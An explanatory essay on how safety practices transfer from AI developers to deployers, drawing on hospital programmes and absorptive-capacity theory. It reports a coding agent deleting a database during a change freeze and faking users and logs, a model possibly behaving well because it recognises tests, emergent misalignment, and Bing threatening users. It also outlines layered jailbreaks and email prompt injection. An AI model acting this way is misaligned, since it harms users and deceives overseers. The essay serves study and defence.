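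Incomplete copying may explain why the programme had no measurable extra benefit, but another strong explanation is that English units had already improved before it began. They started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate and had been under pressure to improve for years. In most of the units that changed little, staff thought they had already solved the problem, and in one, someone changed "Matching Michigan" on a file to "Exceeding Michigan". The two units outside the programme also knew the recommended procedures and used them widely.

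The comparison may also have understated the programme's effect. The waiting units could have heard about the programme and started early, in which case it caused some of their improvement. The infection counts are another problem, since *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that both the incomplete copy and the earlier improvements mattered. The earlier improvements matter more for transferring a practice, because they show that units could achieve low infection rates without Michigan's community. The procedures were probably essential, and the community was one of several ways to make people follow them reliably. A recipient that already has another way may not need to copy the community, but it can know this only if someone has worked out what the community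 was for.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items that the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting the sponges. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009), comparing 3,733 patients before it was introduced with 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

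This was a remarkable result for a one-page checklist. But the trial had no separate comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed, as could the staff's knowledge that researchers were studying them. According to the paper, the checklist probably worked in several ways at once, by changing both individual steps and how the team behaved.

Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after adoption. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent reduction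 to a 3 per cent increase. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but not one close to the halving of deaths in the first trial.

Weak implementation is a plausible reason. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams probably hadn't really used the checklist. The hospitals in the first trial had volunteered, and local research teams had taught the staff. Ontario's hospitals were responding to a provincial policy, and three months was little time to learn.

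Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the first trial's rate after it. In the first trial, deaths fell most in the four hospitals in poorer countries. The drop in the four in richer countries, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, was small enough to be due to chance.

A Norwegian trial makes it less likely that the checklist is useless in rich countries. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two hospitals began to use it, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Together with the Ontario result, this suggests that what people do around the checklist matters a great deal. But because the trial randomised the whole package, a hospital still can't learn from it which of the 19 items, or which conversations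 about them, prevent the complications.

### AI safeguards that depend on each other

A developer's safeguards depend on its training data, reward signals, filters and monitoring, and changing one of these can alter the effect of another. In 2026, for example, Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning, which made that reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

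In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, and that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. They cite the 737 MAX-8, where Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well on a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX-8, Boeing didn't tell the pilots about the differences, and two airliners crashed. A deployer makes a similar mistake if it assumes that a filter that worked in the developer's chatbot will work in its own product.

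Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests show how a developer can miss such a dependence in its own work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter for users' messages and another for the model's answers. In automated tests, the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But the second filter checked answers without the questions, and an answer can look harmless on its own. A rival that copied the filters perfectly would have copied this weakness too. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, introduced a version that reads the question and answer together.

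Overlapping safeguards can make copying easier, because the recipient can get one layer wrong and still have the others. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together a tenth of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the failures would coincide.

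Attackers can also remove some of the protection that layered safeguards seem to provide. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of safeguards that blocked every harmful request in one test set under ordinary attacks. When they attacked the layers one at a time and then combined the attacks that had worked, 71 per cent of the requests succeeded. A developer that doesn't understand how its layers protect each other may therefore give a recipient false confidence in all of them.

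### Repeating a developer's safety training on other models

Safety training is easier to study than a hospital programme, because researchers can apply the same method to many models. But outside researchers mostly have to use models with public parameters, which tend to be smaller than the developers' own.

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Further training then uses an AI's judgements of which answers follow the principles better. In *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), Xue Zhang repeated the procedure on Llama 3-8B, which has about a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's model. Successful attacks fell by 40.8 per cent, but helpfulness fell by 9.8 per cent. The final model showed signs of collapse, which is damage caused by training on its own flawed output.

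Zhang's explanation for the collapse was that small models may not write well enough to improve themselves. This is reasonable but hard to confirm, because Zhang also used a different algorithm for the last stage of training. Any of these changes, or a combination of them, could have been the cause.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Menke and Tan (2025) tested only the self-criticism step, using four small models whose refusal training had been removed. They found that self-criticism made the Llama-based models' answers much less harmful but helped the other models less. The instructions were the same, so something about the models made the difference. A recipient whose model comes from another family can't assume it will get the published result.

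OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to open reasoning models. Training on only 1,000 examples raised the models' safety scores by an average of 40 per cent and lowered their reasoning scores by 1.1 per cent. This is encouraging evidence that the approach works outside OpenAI, but it is not quite a replication. The researchers left out reinforcement learning, the second stage of OpenAI's method, and trained on reasoning written by another company's model.

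In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models?*, Zhexin Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking what makes such training work. They first trained models on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but this barely improved their safety. Training worked much better after the researchers identified and corrected three recurring faults in the examples. When they then replaced the long reasoning in the examples with short or formulaic reasoning, the trained models were about as safe.

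This casts doubt on the natural explanation of deliberative alignment, that models become safer because they think carefully about the rules. Careful thinking may still matter for difficult cases that the tests did not include. But a developer that copied the method for its long reasoning might be keeping a part it doesn't need and neglecting to clean the examples.

These studies find that the general methods often carry over, though the size of the benefit varies and side effects appear. They provide less evidence about whether anyone could reproduce the safety of a leading commercial model, because outsiders don't have its training data and the company has usually combined the published method with many others.

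### Removing one component at a time

Machine-learning researchers often investigate causes through ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes. They can train two copies of a model, changing only one part of the training, and give both the same questions. Hospitals can't run this comparison because they can't copy patients, so it should be easier in AI than in medicine to learn which parts of a practice are effective.

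In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI removed the safety data from one training stage at a time. The resulting models were safer than a model with no safety data in either stage but less safe than one with it in both. This suggests that both stages contribute, so a recipient that copies only one will probably get a weaker result.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) went further by training models from scratch with and without text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The models that had never seen this text resisted being taught it for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt. The data filter would therefore have looked sufficient in a test of what the models had memorised, but nearly useless in a test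 with documents in the prompt. An ablation shows only how a component performs against the attacks tested, and whoever adopts the component may face different ones.

Ablations can also mislead when safeguards overlap. Suppose two filters catch the same 90 attacks out of 100. Removing either one changes nothing, so a tester who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would let all 100 attacks through. Testing every combination solves this problem but soon becomes impractical, since four safeguards have 16 combinations and 20 have more than a million. If one component is the training data, each combination may also require a new training run. Developers can test the few combinations of safeguards they think are most likely to interact, but they need some understanding of the system to choose them.

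Even a clear improvement can have an uncertain cause. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to deceive their users or secretly break rules. After the training, OpenAI's o3 took such covert actions in 0.4 per cent of test cases, down from 13 per cent. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that it behaved better when its reasoning included this. The researchers could not rule out that the training had worked partly by making the model better at recognising tests. A recipient that repeated the training and the tests would probably see the same improvement, but still not know how much of it came from the model recognising tests.

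Rare harms make it much harder to tell which parts of a practice work. If a harmful event never occurs in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations, they would need three million conversations without a failure. Comparisons need even more data. Suppose that removing a monitor doubles the rate of some serious failure from one to two in 100,000 conversations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, testers would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version of the system, and people or automated graders would have to judge them all correctly. Michigan's infections were common enough to count in a few months, but developers hope never to see the worst harms their safeguards are meant to prevent.

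A developer cannot responsibly switch off a safeguard against biological weapons for half its customers to measure the effect. It can instead use artificial attacks, which make failures frequent enough to measure, or plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many its monitors catch. These tests work well for common attacks and known kinds of misbehaviour, but they are much less informative about dangers that nobody thought to imitate. A model that recognises planted cases may also behave differently in real ones.

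## What a recipient must already know

Even if a developer knew exactly which parts of a safeguard prevented harm, a recipient might be unable to use its explanation. Absorptive capacity, the recipient's ability to use outside knowledge, had the largest weight in Szulanski's survey. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that this ability depends mainly on what an organisation already knows.

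In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they understood programming concepts better. A security engineer who has looked for flaws in ordinary software has a similar advantage when reading a report on attacks against chatbots, and can probably guess which attacks would work on their company's own product. A compliance officer might understand every sentence of the same report and still not know what to test.

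A recipient organization needs more than one well-informed person. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues, but those colleagues still need some background to understand them. They also need to know different things from each other, because people who all have the same training communicate easily but tend to miss ideas from elsewhere. A red team of machine-learning engineers might work together smoothly but overlook a dosage error that a nurse would notice.

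### Research as a way of learning

Economists had usually treated company research as a source of new knowledge, and assumed that other firms could pick up the results for nothing once they leaked out. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that doing research also makes a firm better at using other people's research. They wrote the knowledge that firm i gains in a given period as

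zᵢ = Mᵢ + γᵢ(θ ΣMⱼ + T)

Mᵢ is the firm's own research, and ΣMⱼ is the total done by its rivals. θ is the share of the rivals' knowledge that spills over, for example through publications or products that anyone can examine. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. γᵢ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of knowledge from both sources that it can use. It rises with the firm's own research, but by less with each extra unit.

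Suppose two AI companies each do 10 units of safety research. Their rivals do 200 units, half of which spills over, and universities add 20, so the two companies have 120 units of outside knowledge to learn from. Most of the outside research is about chatbots, so the company that makes chatbots can use 60 per cent of it, while the one that makes image generators can use 10 per cent. The chatbot company gains 10 + 0.6 × 120 = 82 units of knowledge and the image company gains 10 + 0.1 × 120 = 22. If the rivals then publish everything, the outside knowledge grows to 220 units.

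| | Chatbot company (γ = 0.6) | Image company (γ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of rivals' knowledge spills over (θ = 0.5) | 82 | 22 |
| All of it spills over (θ = 1) | 142 | 32 |
| Gain from full publication | 60 | 10 |

The image company knows the least, yet full publication helps it least, and the gap between the two companies grows from 60 units to 110. A bank that deploys a chatbot isn't a rival of AI developers, so their published research would count as part of T in the bank's equation, but γ limits how much of that research the bank can use, too.

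A larger gain in knowledge does not always bring a larger gain in safety, however, because the first few lessons may prevent the most obvious accidents. If a company's remaining risk were proportional to 1/z, full publication would reduce the image company's risk by 0.014 and the chatbot company's by only 0.005. Publishing can therefore reduce risk the most for the company that learns least from it, provided that company can use at least some of what is published.

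The two companies do the same amount of research, so their different values of γ must come from how hard the outside knowledge is for each to learn. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, uses the formula γ = 1 − e^(−M/δ), where M is the amount of research and δ is the difficulty of learning. With M = 10, a γ of 0.6 implies a difficulty of about 11, and a γ of 0.1 implies about 95.

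The formula also shows how much a company gains from doing more research itself. If the image company does 11 units of research instead of 10 while half of its rivals' knowledge spills over, it gains about 2.1 units of knowledge, one from the research and 1.1 from understanding others' work better. With full publication, the gain is about 3.1 units. Cohen and Levinthal therefore concluded that spillovers give each firm a reason to do more research of its own, because there is more to learn from others. Spillovers also discourage research, as economists had expected, because rivals benefit from it for free. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much a firm loses when its rivals improve.

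Dreyfus adds that finding outside knowledge takes effort, even before anyone tries to understand it. A developer's safety team probably hears about a useful new test from friends within days, while a hospital may never come across it.

### Falling too far behind to catch up

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". Later knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, so each year of neglect makes learning harder the next year. The firm is also less likely to notice that it needs to learn. Cohen and Levinthal note the irony that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge the value of having more.

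At a clinic that has never tested a model, for example, managers see no failures because nobody is looking for any, and they conclude that they don't need anyone who can test. A serious incident might change their minds, but they would have to build that skill from nothing while the models kept changing.

Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* describes the same trap for countries. When a country's absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not strengthen its incentive to build that capacity, so poorer countries can stay behind unless governments invest in education and research. New safety papers may likewise give the clinic no more reason to hire someone who can read them.

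### How well the evidence supports the theory

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. They reasoned that if companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more where outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. Basic science is usually harder to absorb than applied science because nobody produces it with a particular company's needs in mind. As they predicted, spending rose more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. Computer science, though an applied field, had an effect more like that of a basic science. They suggested this was because it was advancing so quickly that companies needed more researchers just to keep up, which is even more true of AI now.

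The test is indirect because it measured how much companies spent on research, not how much they learned, and other features of science-based industries could explain the spending. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) lists later studies that support the idea with other data, including a panel of industries in 13 countries and a case study of drug companies.

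Leahy and Neary also found two faults in the equation. It makes γ independent of how much research rivals do, so a team able to use a tenth of 20 papers could also use a tenth of 20,000. And Cohen and Levinthal assumed that a firm's own research always does more to help it learn when outside knowledge is harder to absorb, but research can't help at all if the knowledge is impossible to absorb. The formula Dreyfus uses avoids the second fault. Under it, the extra unit of research that was worth 2.1 units to the image company is worth 5.2 to the chatbot company, for which learning is easier.

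### Understanding a practice without using it

Shaker Zahra and Gerard George's influential 2002 revision separated potential absorptive capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, from realised absorptive capacity, the ability to combine that knowledge with existing work and use it. For example, an insurer might send its staff to conferences on red-teaming, and they might learn to explain it well, while the company kept releasing chatbots without red-teaming them. More training would do little for this insurer, because its potential capacity would already be high while its realised capacity was close to zero.

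Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin argued in 1998 that absorptive capacity also depends on who the teacher is. In research alliances between drug companies and biotechnology firms, they found that the drug companies learned more from partners whose basic scientific knowledge resembled their own. Several similarities in how the partners organised research and paid people mattered too. Together, these similarities explained learning better than the standard measure, the learning firm's research spending.

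A hospital may therefore learn more about testing AI from another hospital than from the model's developer, because the other hospital has similar patients and much the same committees. This may be so even though the developer knows far more about testing. Learning from other hospitals would be worth trying, but a study of drug research can't show that it works for safety practices.

The concept of absorptive capacity has become so popular that researchers often use it carelessly. According to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited it in its first 20 years. Lane, Balaji Koka and Seemantini Pathak reviewed 289 papers in 2006 and concluded that researchers had come to treat it as something firms possess, often without examining what it consists of. Many studies measure it by research spending, which would give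 almost every bank and hospital a score near zero for AI. Szulanski instead asked people whether the recipient had the necessary skills. Because these measures differ, his result and the economists' results support each other less than the shared name suggests.

Anne Marie Knott raised a different objection in 2008. Companies that spend heavily on research are usually close to the frontier, so they should have less to learn from others. She proposed that some companies are better at turning research into results, and spend more on it because they get a higher return. If she is right, a deployer that copied a developer's research budget might not become better at learning from others.

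### Expertise and training in responsible AI

Researchers who study AI companies mostly ask practitioners what makes their work difficult, and practitioners very often mention a lack of knowledge. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy, explaining a model's decisions and safety. More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners did not have enough expertise and training, even when responsible AI was their job.

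Some of the studies show people misusing tools they didn't understand. Data scientists trusted charts meant to explain a model's behaviour, and used them to explain away results that should have worried them. Practitioners who wanted to remove gender bias deleted the column recording sex, which doesn't work well because other information in the data can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then chose from the results to argue that the model was fair. In all these cases, people had received the tool without the knowledge needed to use it properly. The tool may even have done harm by making poor judgements look scientific.

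Deng and colleagues also describe progress. In the earlier studies, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. By 2023 more developers knew about it, and some companies had dedicated staff and regular testing. But awareness grew faster than skill. Several studies found that generative AI had worsened the shortage of skill, because a chatbot can produce so many different outputs that practitioners struggle to say what a fair one would be.

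The figure of 120 studies counts papers that mention a lack of expertise. A paper can mention a problem that only a few of its interviewees had, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies lack expertise. Most of the studies relied on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many practitioners evidently face both obstacles, and interviews can't show how much either would matter without the other.

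### Product managers and governance staff

Product managers coordinate the engineers, designers and others who build a product. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 303 people in product-management roles about the responsible practices they had adopted when using generative AI. About 43 per cent had taken training in ethical or responsible AI and 25.4 per cent had audited the AI tools, but only 14.2 per cent had done adversarial testing such as red-teaming. This gap between training and testing looks like Zahra and George's distinction, since many people had learned about responsible AI without carrying out its more demanding practices.

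The survey doesn't show that only 14.2 per cent of companies do adversarial testing. The respondents came from an online panel and worked in many industries. Only about half were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Some only used AI tools in their everyday work, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails has little reason to red-team it. A product manager at a company with its own red team could also truthfully answer no.

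Some 77 per cent of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use looked like, while 39 per cent mentioned a lack of training. The two problems are hard to separate, because someone who knew more about testing would need less guidance. One of the 25 product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed said, "A lot of people don't know what to test." Another trusted that people elsewhere in the company had already approved the tool.

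Adversarial testing was much more common where the company had a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues report an odds ratio of 14.44 and describe it as making the practice about 14 times more likely, which slightly misreads the number. If 3 per cent of respondents at companies without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply about 31 per cent at companies with one, which is roughly ten times as many and still a very large difference. But companies with skilled staff may be more likely both to write policies and to do this testing, so a policy alone might have much less effect.

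Surveys of governance staff seem more encouraging. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries. About 77 per cent said their organisations were working on AI governance, as did 30 per cent of those at organisations not yet using AI. IBM reported in the same year that 26 per cent of organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 11 per cent two years earlier.

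But about half of the governance professionals in the IAPP survey worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. A privacy lawyer's knowledge helps a lot with understanding a new regulation but very little with understanding a method for attacking a model. These organisations can probably absorb documents much more easily than testing practices. People who belong to a governance association are also likely to work for employers that take governance seriously, so the true figures may be lower.

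### Hospitals that test AI on their own patients

A national survey of American hospitals provides unusually good evidence on what deployers do. Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used such models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals using models, 61 per cent had checked the accuracy of at least some of them on their own patients' data, and 44 per cent had checked for bias.

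Local checks matter because a model can perform much worse on one hospital's patients than its developer expects. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model that the records company Epic built to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. A hospital without staff who could run such a test would have seen a steady stream of alerts and might reasonably have assumed the model was working.

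Hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test models locally. Cohen and Levinthal would predict something close to this, since people who have built a model know how one can go wrong and already have the data and software to check. However, hospitals with higher profits and those belonging to larger systems also tested more. Money may have paid for both the building and the testing, and a survey at one point in time can't show that building came first.

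The survey also counts a hospital as testing its models no matter how careful the tests were, and it covers predictive models, not chatbots. A sepsis prediction eventually turns out right or wrong, so a hospital can count the errors. Testing a chatbot that answers patients' questions is harder because somebody has to decide which answers could have hurt a patient. The 2023 figures therefore probably overstate how many hospitals could red-team a chatbot, although some will have learned to since.

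### Large developers, small developers and deployers

The largest developers have the most absorptive capacity for safety practices, but they don't all use it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four included Meta and xAI, which had the money and engineers to do it. The institute could judge only what companies disclosed, and practices may have changed since, but a lack of skill doesn't plausibly explain Meta's result.

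Small developers often understand the research nearly as well as large ones but have nobody to spare. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups had more trouble than large technology companies getting support for responsible AI. Practitioners in small firms knew they should test for bias, but the pressure to survive left little time for it. In Zahra and George's terms, their potential capacity may be quite high while their realised capacity is low. Such a start-up would benefit more from a test that takes an hour to run than from a course on why testing matters.

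A large bank may have decades of experience checking statistical models for lending, which gives it a head start over a small clinic even if the bank has never trained a chatbot. But both deployers know things the developer doesn't. The clinic's receptionists, for example, know what frightened patients ask at night, and its doctors know which wrong answers would be dangerous. Deployers usually need someone who can turn this knowledge into tests, and European law already requires competent human oversight for some uses. A course on how language models work would teach only part of the skills needed for this work.

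### Buying expertise from outside evaluators

A deployer without skilled staff can hire a specialist firm to red-team its product. Cohen and Levinthal thought that companies could buy absorptive capacity only to a limited extent, whether by hiring people, paying consultants or acquiring another firm. Much of the necessary knowledge is about the company itself, such as its routines and goals, and people learn it only by working there. They cite research showing that even new technical employees take considerable time to become fully useful.

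An outside evaluator can supply general skills, such as knowledge of current jailbreaks. A small deployer is probably better off buying these skills than developing them, because they go out of date quickly and the evaluator can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. The evaluator will know much less about which failures would harm a particular hospital's patients or who has the authority to switch off its chatbot. If nobody at the hospital can explain this, the evaluator's report may be competent but largely irrelevant.

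AI companies have had similar trouble getting expertise from doctors and other specialists. Deng and colleagues describe teams that couldn't get outside experts to help evaluate their models because the timetables didn't match and the budget was too small. In the studies of health care, privacy rules also made it hard for developers to show internal data to clinicians. Getting outside expertise is therefore difficult even for organisations that know what they want.

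Organisations that don't know what they want also have trouble judging what they're offered. Cohen and Levinthal note that markets for information often fail because buyers can't judge its value, and sellers may exploit that. A clinic that has never seen a good red-team report can't easily tell it from a bad one, and the worse evaluator may well be cheaper. Certifying evaluators, as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do, could help.

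The deployer's staff also learn less if outsiders do all the work. In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, absorptive capacity is largely a by-product of doing related work yourself. A bank that outsources every test may get good results for years without getting any better at understanding them. It could avoid this by having one or two employees work beside the evaluators, choose some of the targets and follow up on the findings. That would cost much less than a full red team, and it would give the bank a gatekeeper.

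Cooperation between developers has the same hidden cost. Cohen and Levinthal warn that taking part in a joint research venture is only part of the expense, because each member must also invest in its own ability to use the results. Leahy and Neary show mathematically that this weakens the economic case for encouraging such ventures, even if members share everything. A company that joins an industry forum but assigns nobody to work on what it receives will get little from it.

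### Whether AI agents can supply the missing knowledge

An AI agent could avoid several of these limits. It can read the whole research literature, adapt a published test to a hospital's chatbot, run thousands of attacks overnight and explain the results in ordinary language. In the equation, this would raise γ without increasing M, the hospital's own research. Cohen and Levinthal's theory allows for this. They expected innovations to spread faster when they are fully built into equipment, because users then need less expertise of their own, and gave user-friendly computers as an example.

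An agent could also be a better gatekeeper than most people. A human expert has limited time for basic questions, but a nurse can ask an agent the same thing five times. If the hospital gave the agent access to incident reports and past complaints, it could learn some of the local knowledge that consultants lack. This weakens the argument that a recipient must have the knowledge before it can learn, at least for knowledge that is written down.

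It is less clear that agents solve lockout, because someone still has to think of asking one to test the chatbot. Someone also has to judge the results. A hospital that can't tell a good human evaluator from a bad one will have similar difficulty with an agent, which may test the wrong thing thoroughly and report no problems. If the agent runs on the same model as the chatbot, it may also share some of the chatbot's blind spots.

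No study seems to have compared deployers that use agents with deployers that have their own experts, so we can only guess how far agents can replace in-house knowledge. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by planting the same faults in a chatbot at several dozen clinics, giving some clinics a testing agent, some a human evaluator and some both, and counting how many faults each clinic found and fixed. Counting the fixes would matter as much as counting the finds, because an agent may be excellent at finding problems that nobody at the clinic knows how to fix.

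## What is lost when a model passes from developer to deployer

The problems a clinic can find and fix also depend on what the developer hands over with the model. Developers mostly test a model by itself or inside their own chatbot. The clinic's patients use a product that combines the model with the clinic's instructions, records and booking system, so the developer's test results may not apply to it.

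### What the developer hands over

Most deployers rent access to a model. Their software sends text to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. Others download the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and run the model on their own machines. The effects of safety training are in the weights, so deployers who download them get those effects too. But filters normally run on the developer's servers, where the developer's staff can also look for customers who misuse the model. A hospital that downloads a model to keep patient records in the building loses the filters and the monitoring, unless it installs its own filters and assigns someone to watch for misuse.

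A deployer that rents a model doesn't get everything in the developer's own chatbot. The developer may add long instructions, age limits and links to crisis helplines to the chatbot, outside the model itself. A manager who likes how cautious the chatbot is and then rents the model alone may get less caution than expected.

The developer also supplies documents and usage rules, but a system card can't cover every product customers might build. Deng and colleagues similarly found, across the industry studies they reviewed, that more companies were using toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, but few of these were tailored to a particular product, industry or way of working. Usage rules have the same limit. A toymaker can learn from a rule against endangering children what to avoid, but not how to check whether its toy endangers them.

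### What the deployer adds

If a bank rents a model and builds an assistant for its customers, each thing it adds to the model can invalidate an assumption the developer relied on in testing.

| What the bank adds | Assumption it can break | What might happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The model behaves as it did under the developer's instructions | Told never to turn a customer away, the assistant gives tax advice it would otherwise have declined to give |
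| Further training | The safety training is still intact | After training on the bank's call transcripts, the model refuses fewer harmful requests |
| Private data | Nothing the model reads is secret or hostile | An email in a customer's file contains text that the model treats as a command |
| Tools | A bad answer is only words | The assistant makes a payment instead of explaining how to make one |
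| Permissions | Somebody checks before anything irreversible happens | Small transfers go through without approval |
| Users | The people asking resemble those in the tests | A confused elderly customer believes whatever the assistant tells them |

The deployer's additions also interact. A bank's assistant is fairly safe if it can read customers' email but can't send anything, or if it can send messages but reads only what the bank has written. If it can both read customers' email and send messages, it could follow a command hidden in a stranger's email and send the stranger account details. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, M365 Copilot, that could have exposed a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Security researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers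 had been affected. The paper also describes a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would probably not have predicted either problem, because neither involved a user asking for anything harmful.

Ng and colleagues conclude that the software around an agent should enforce safety by blocking dangerous actions and by requiring evidence that a program can check before accepting a task as finished. They found documentation of anything like the second safeguard in only two of the 12 agent systems they examined. They go too far in saying that the model's training was irrelevant or unhelpful in every incident they cite, since a model less inclined to delete databases would have helped. They also judged afterwards which safeguard could have prevented each of 52 incidents, and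 prevention usually looks easier in hindsight. But the deployer often controls the surrounding software, so their argument does imply that the deployer must do much of the safety work.

The bank also has to keep testing the assistant, because developers replace their models every few months and instructions written for the old model may work differently on the new one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nine let customers choose between models from different developers. A bank that uses such a product can switch models from a menu in a few seconds, and its earlier tests are then a poor guide to how the assistant will behave.

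### How further training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it a bank's vocabulary. It changes the same weights that safety training adjusted, and ordinary examples don't train the model to refuse anything. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety training. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of everyday instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent.

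Later work found that the damage depends heavily on the fine-tuning data and settings. Lei Hsiung and colleagues reported in 2025 that safeguards weaken more when the new examples closely resemble those the developer used for safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so a bank can't check how similar its own data is. In 2025 experiments by Minseon Kim and colleagues, better choices of ordinary settings, such as how much the model changes at each step, cut unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 16 to about 5 per cent. Much of the damage may therefore come from poorly chosen settings, and a deployer could avoid it if somebody told it which settings to use.

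Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws and then asked it unrelated questions. It gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did. They published the result in early 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. A bank testing a model fine-tuned for programming would have little reason to ask such questions. OpenAI found in June 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect, so the problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

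Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and several used small ones, so the percentages are poor predictors of how a 2026 model would behave. The general finding is much more reliable because different teams have repeated it on different models. It means that a fine-tuned model needs new safety tests even if the new data is harmless. Deployers that only write instructions for a model avoid this problem.

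### Two products built on OpenAI models

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft had customised for search and confirmed in March to be an early version of GPT-4. Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. In the most famous one, which lasted about two hours, it told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

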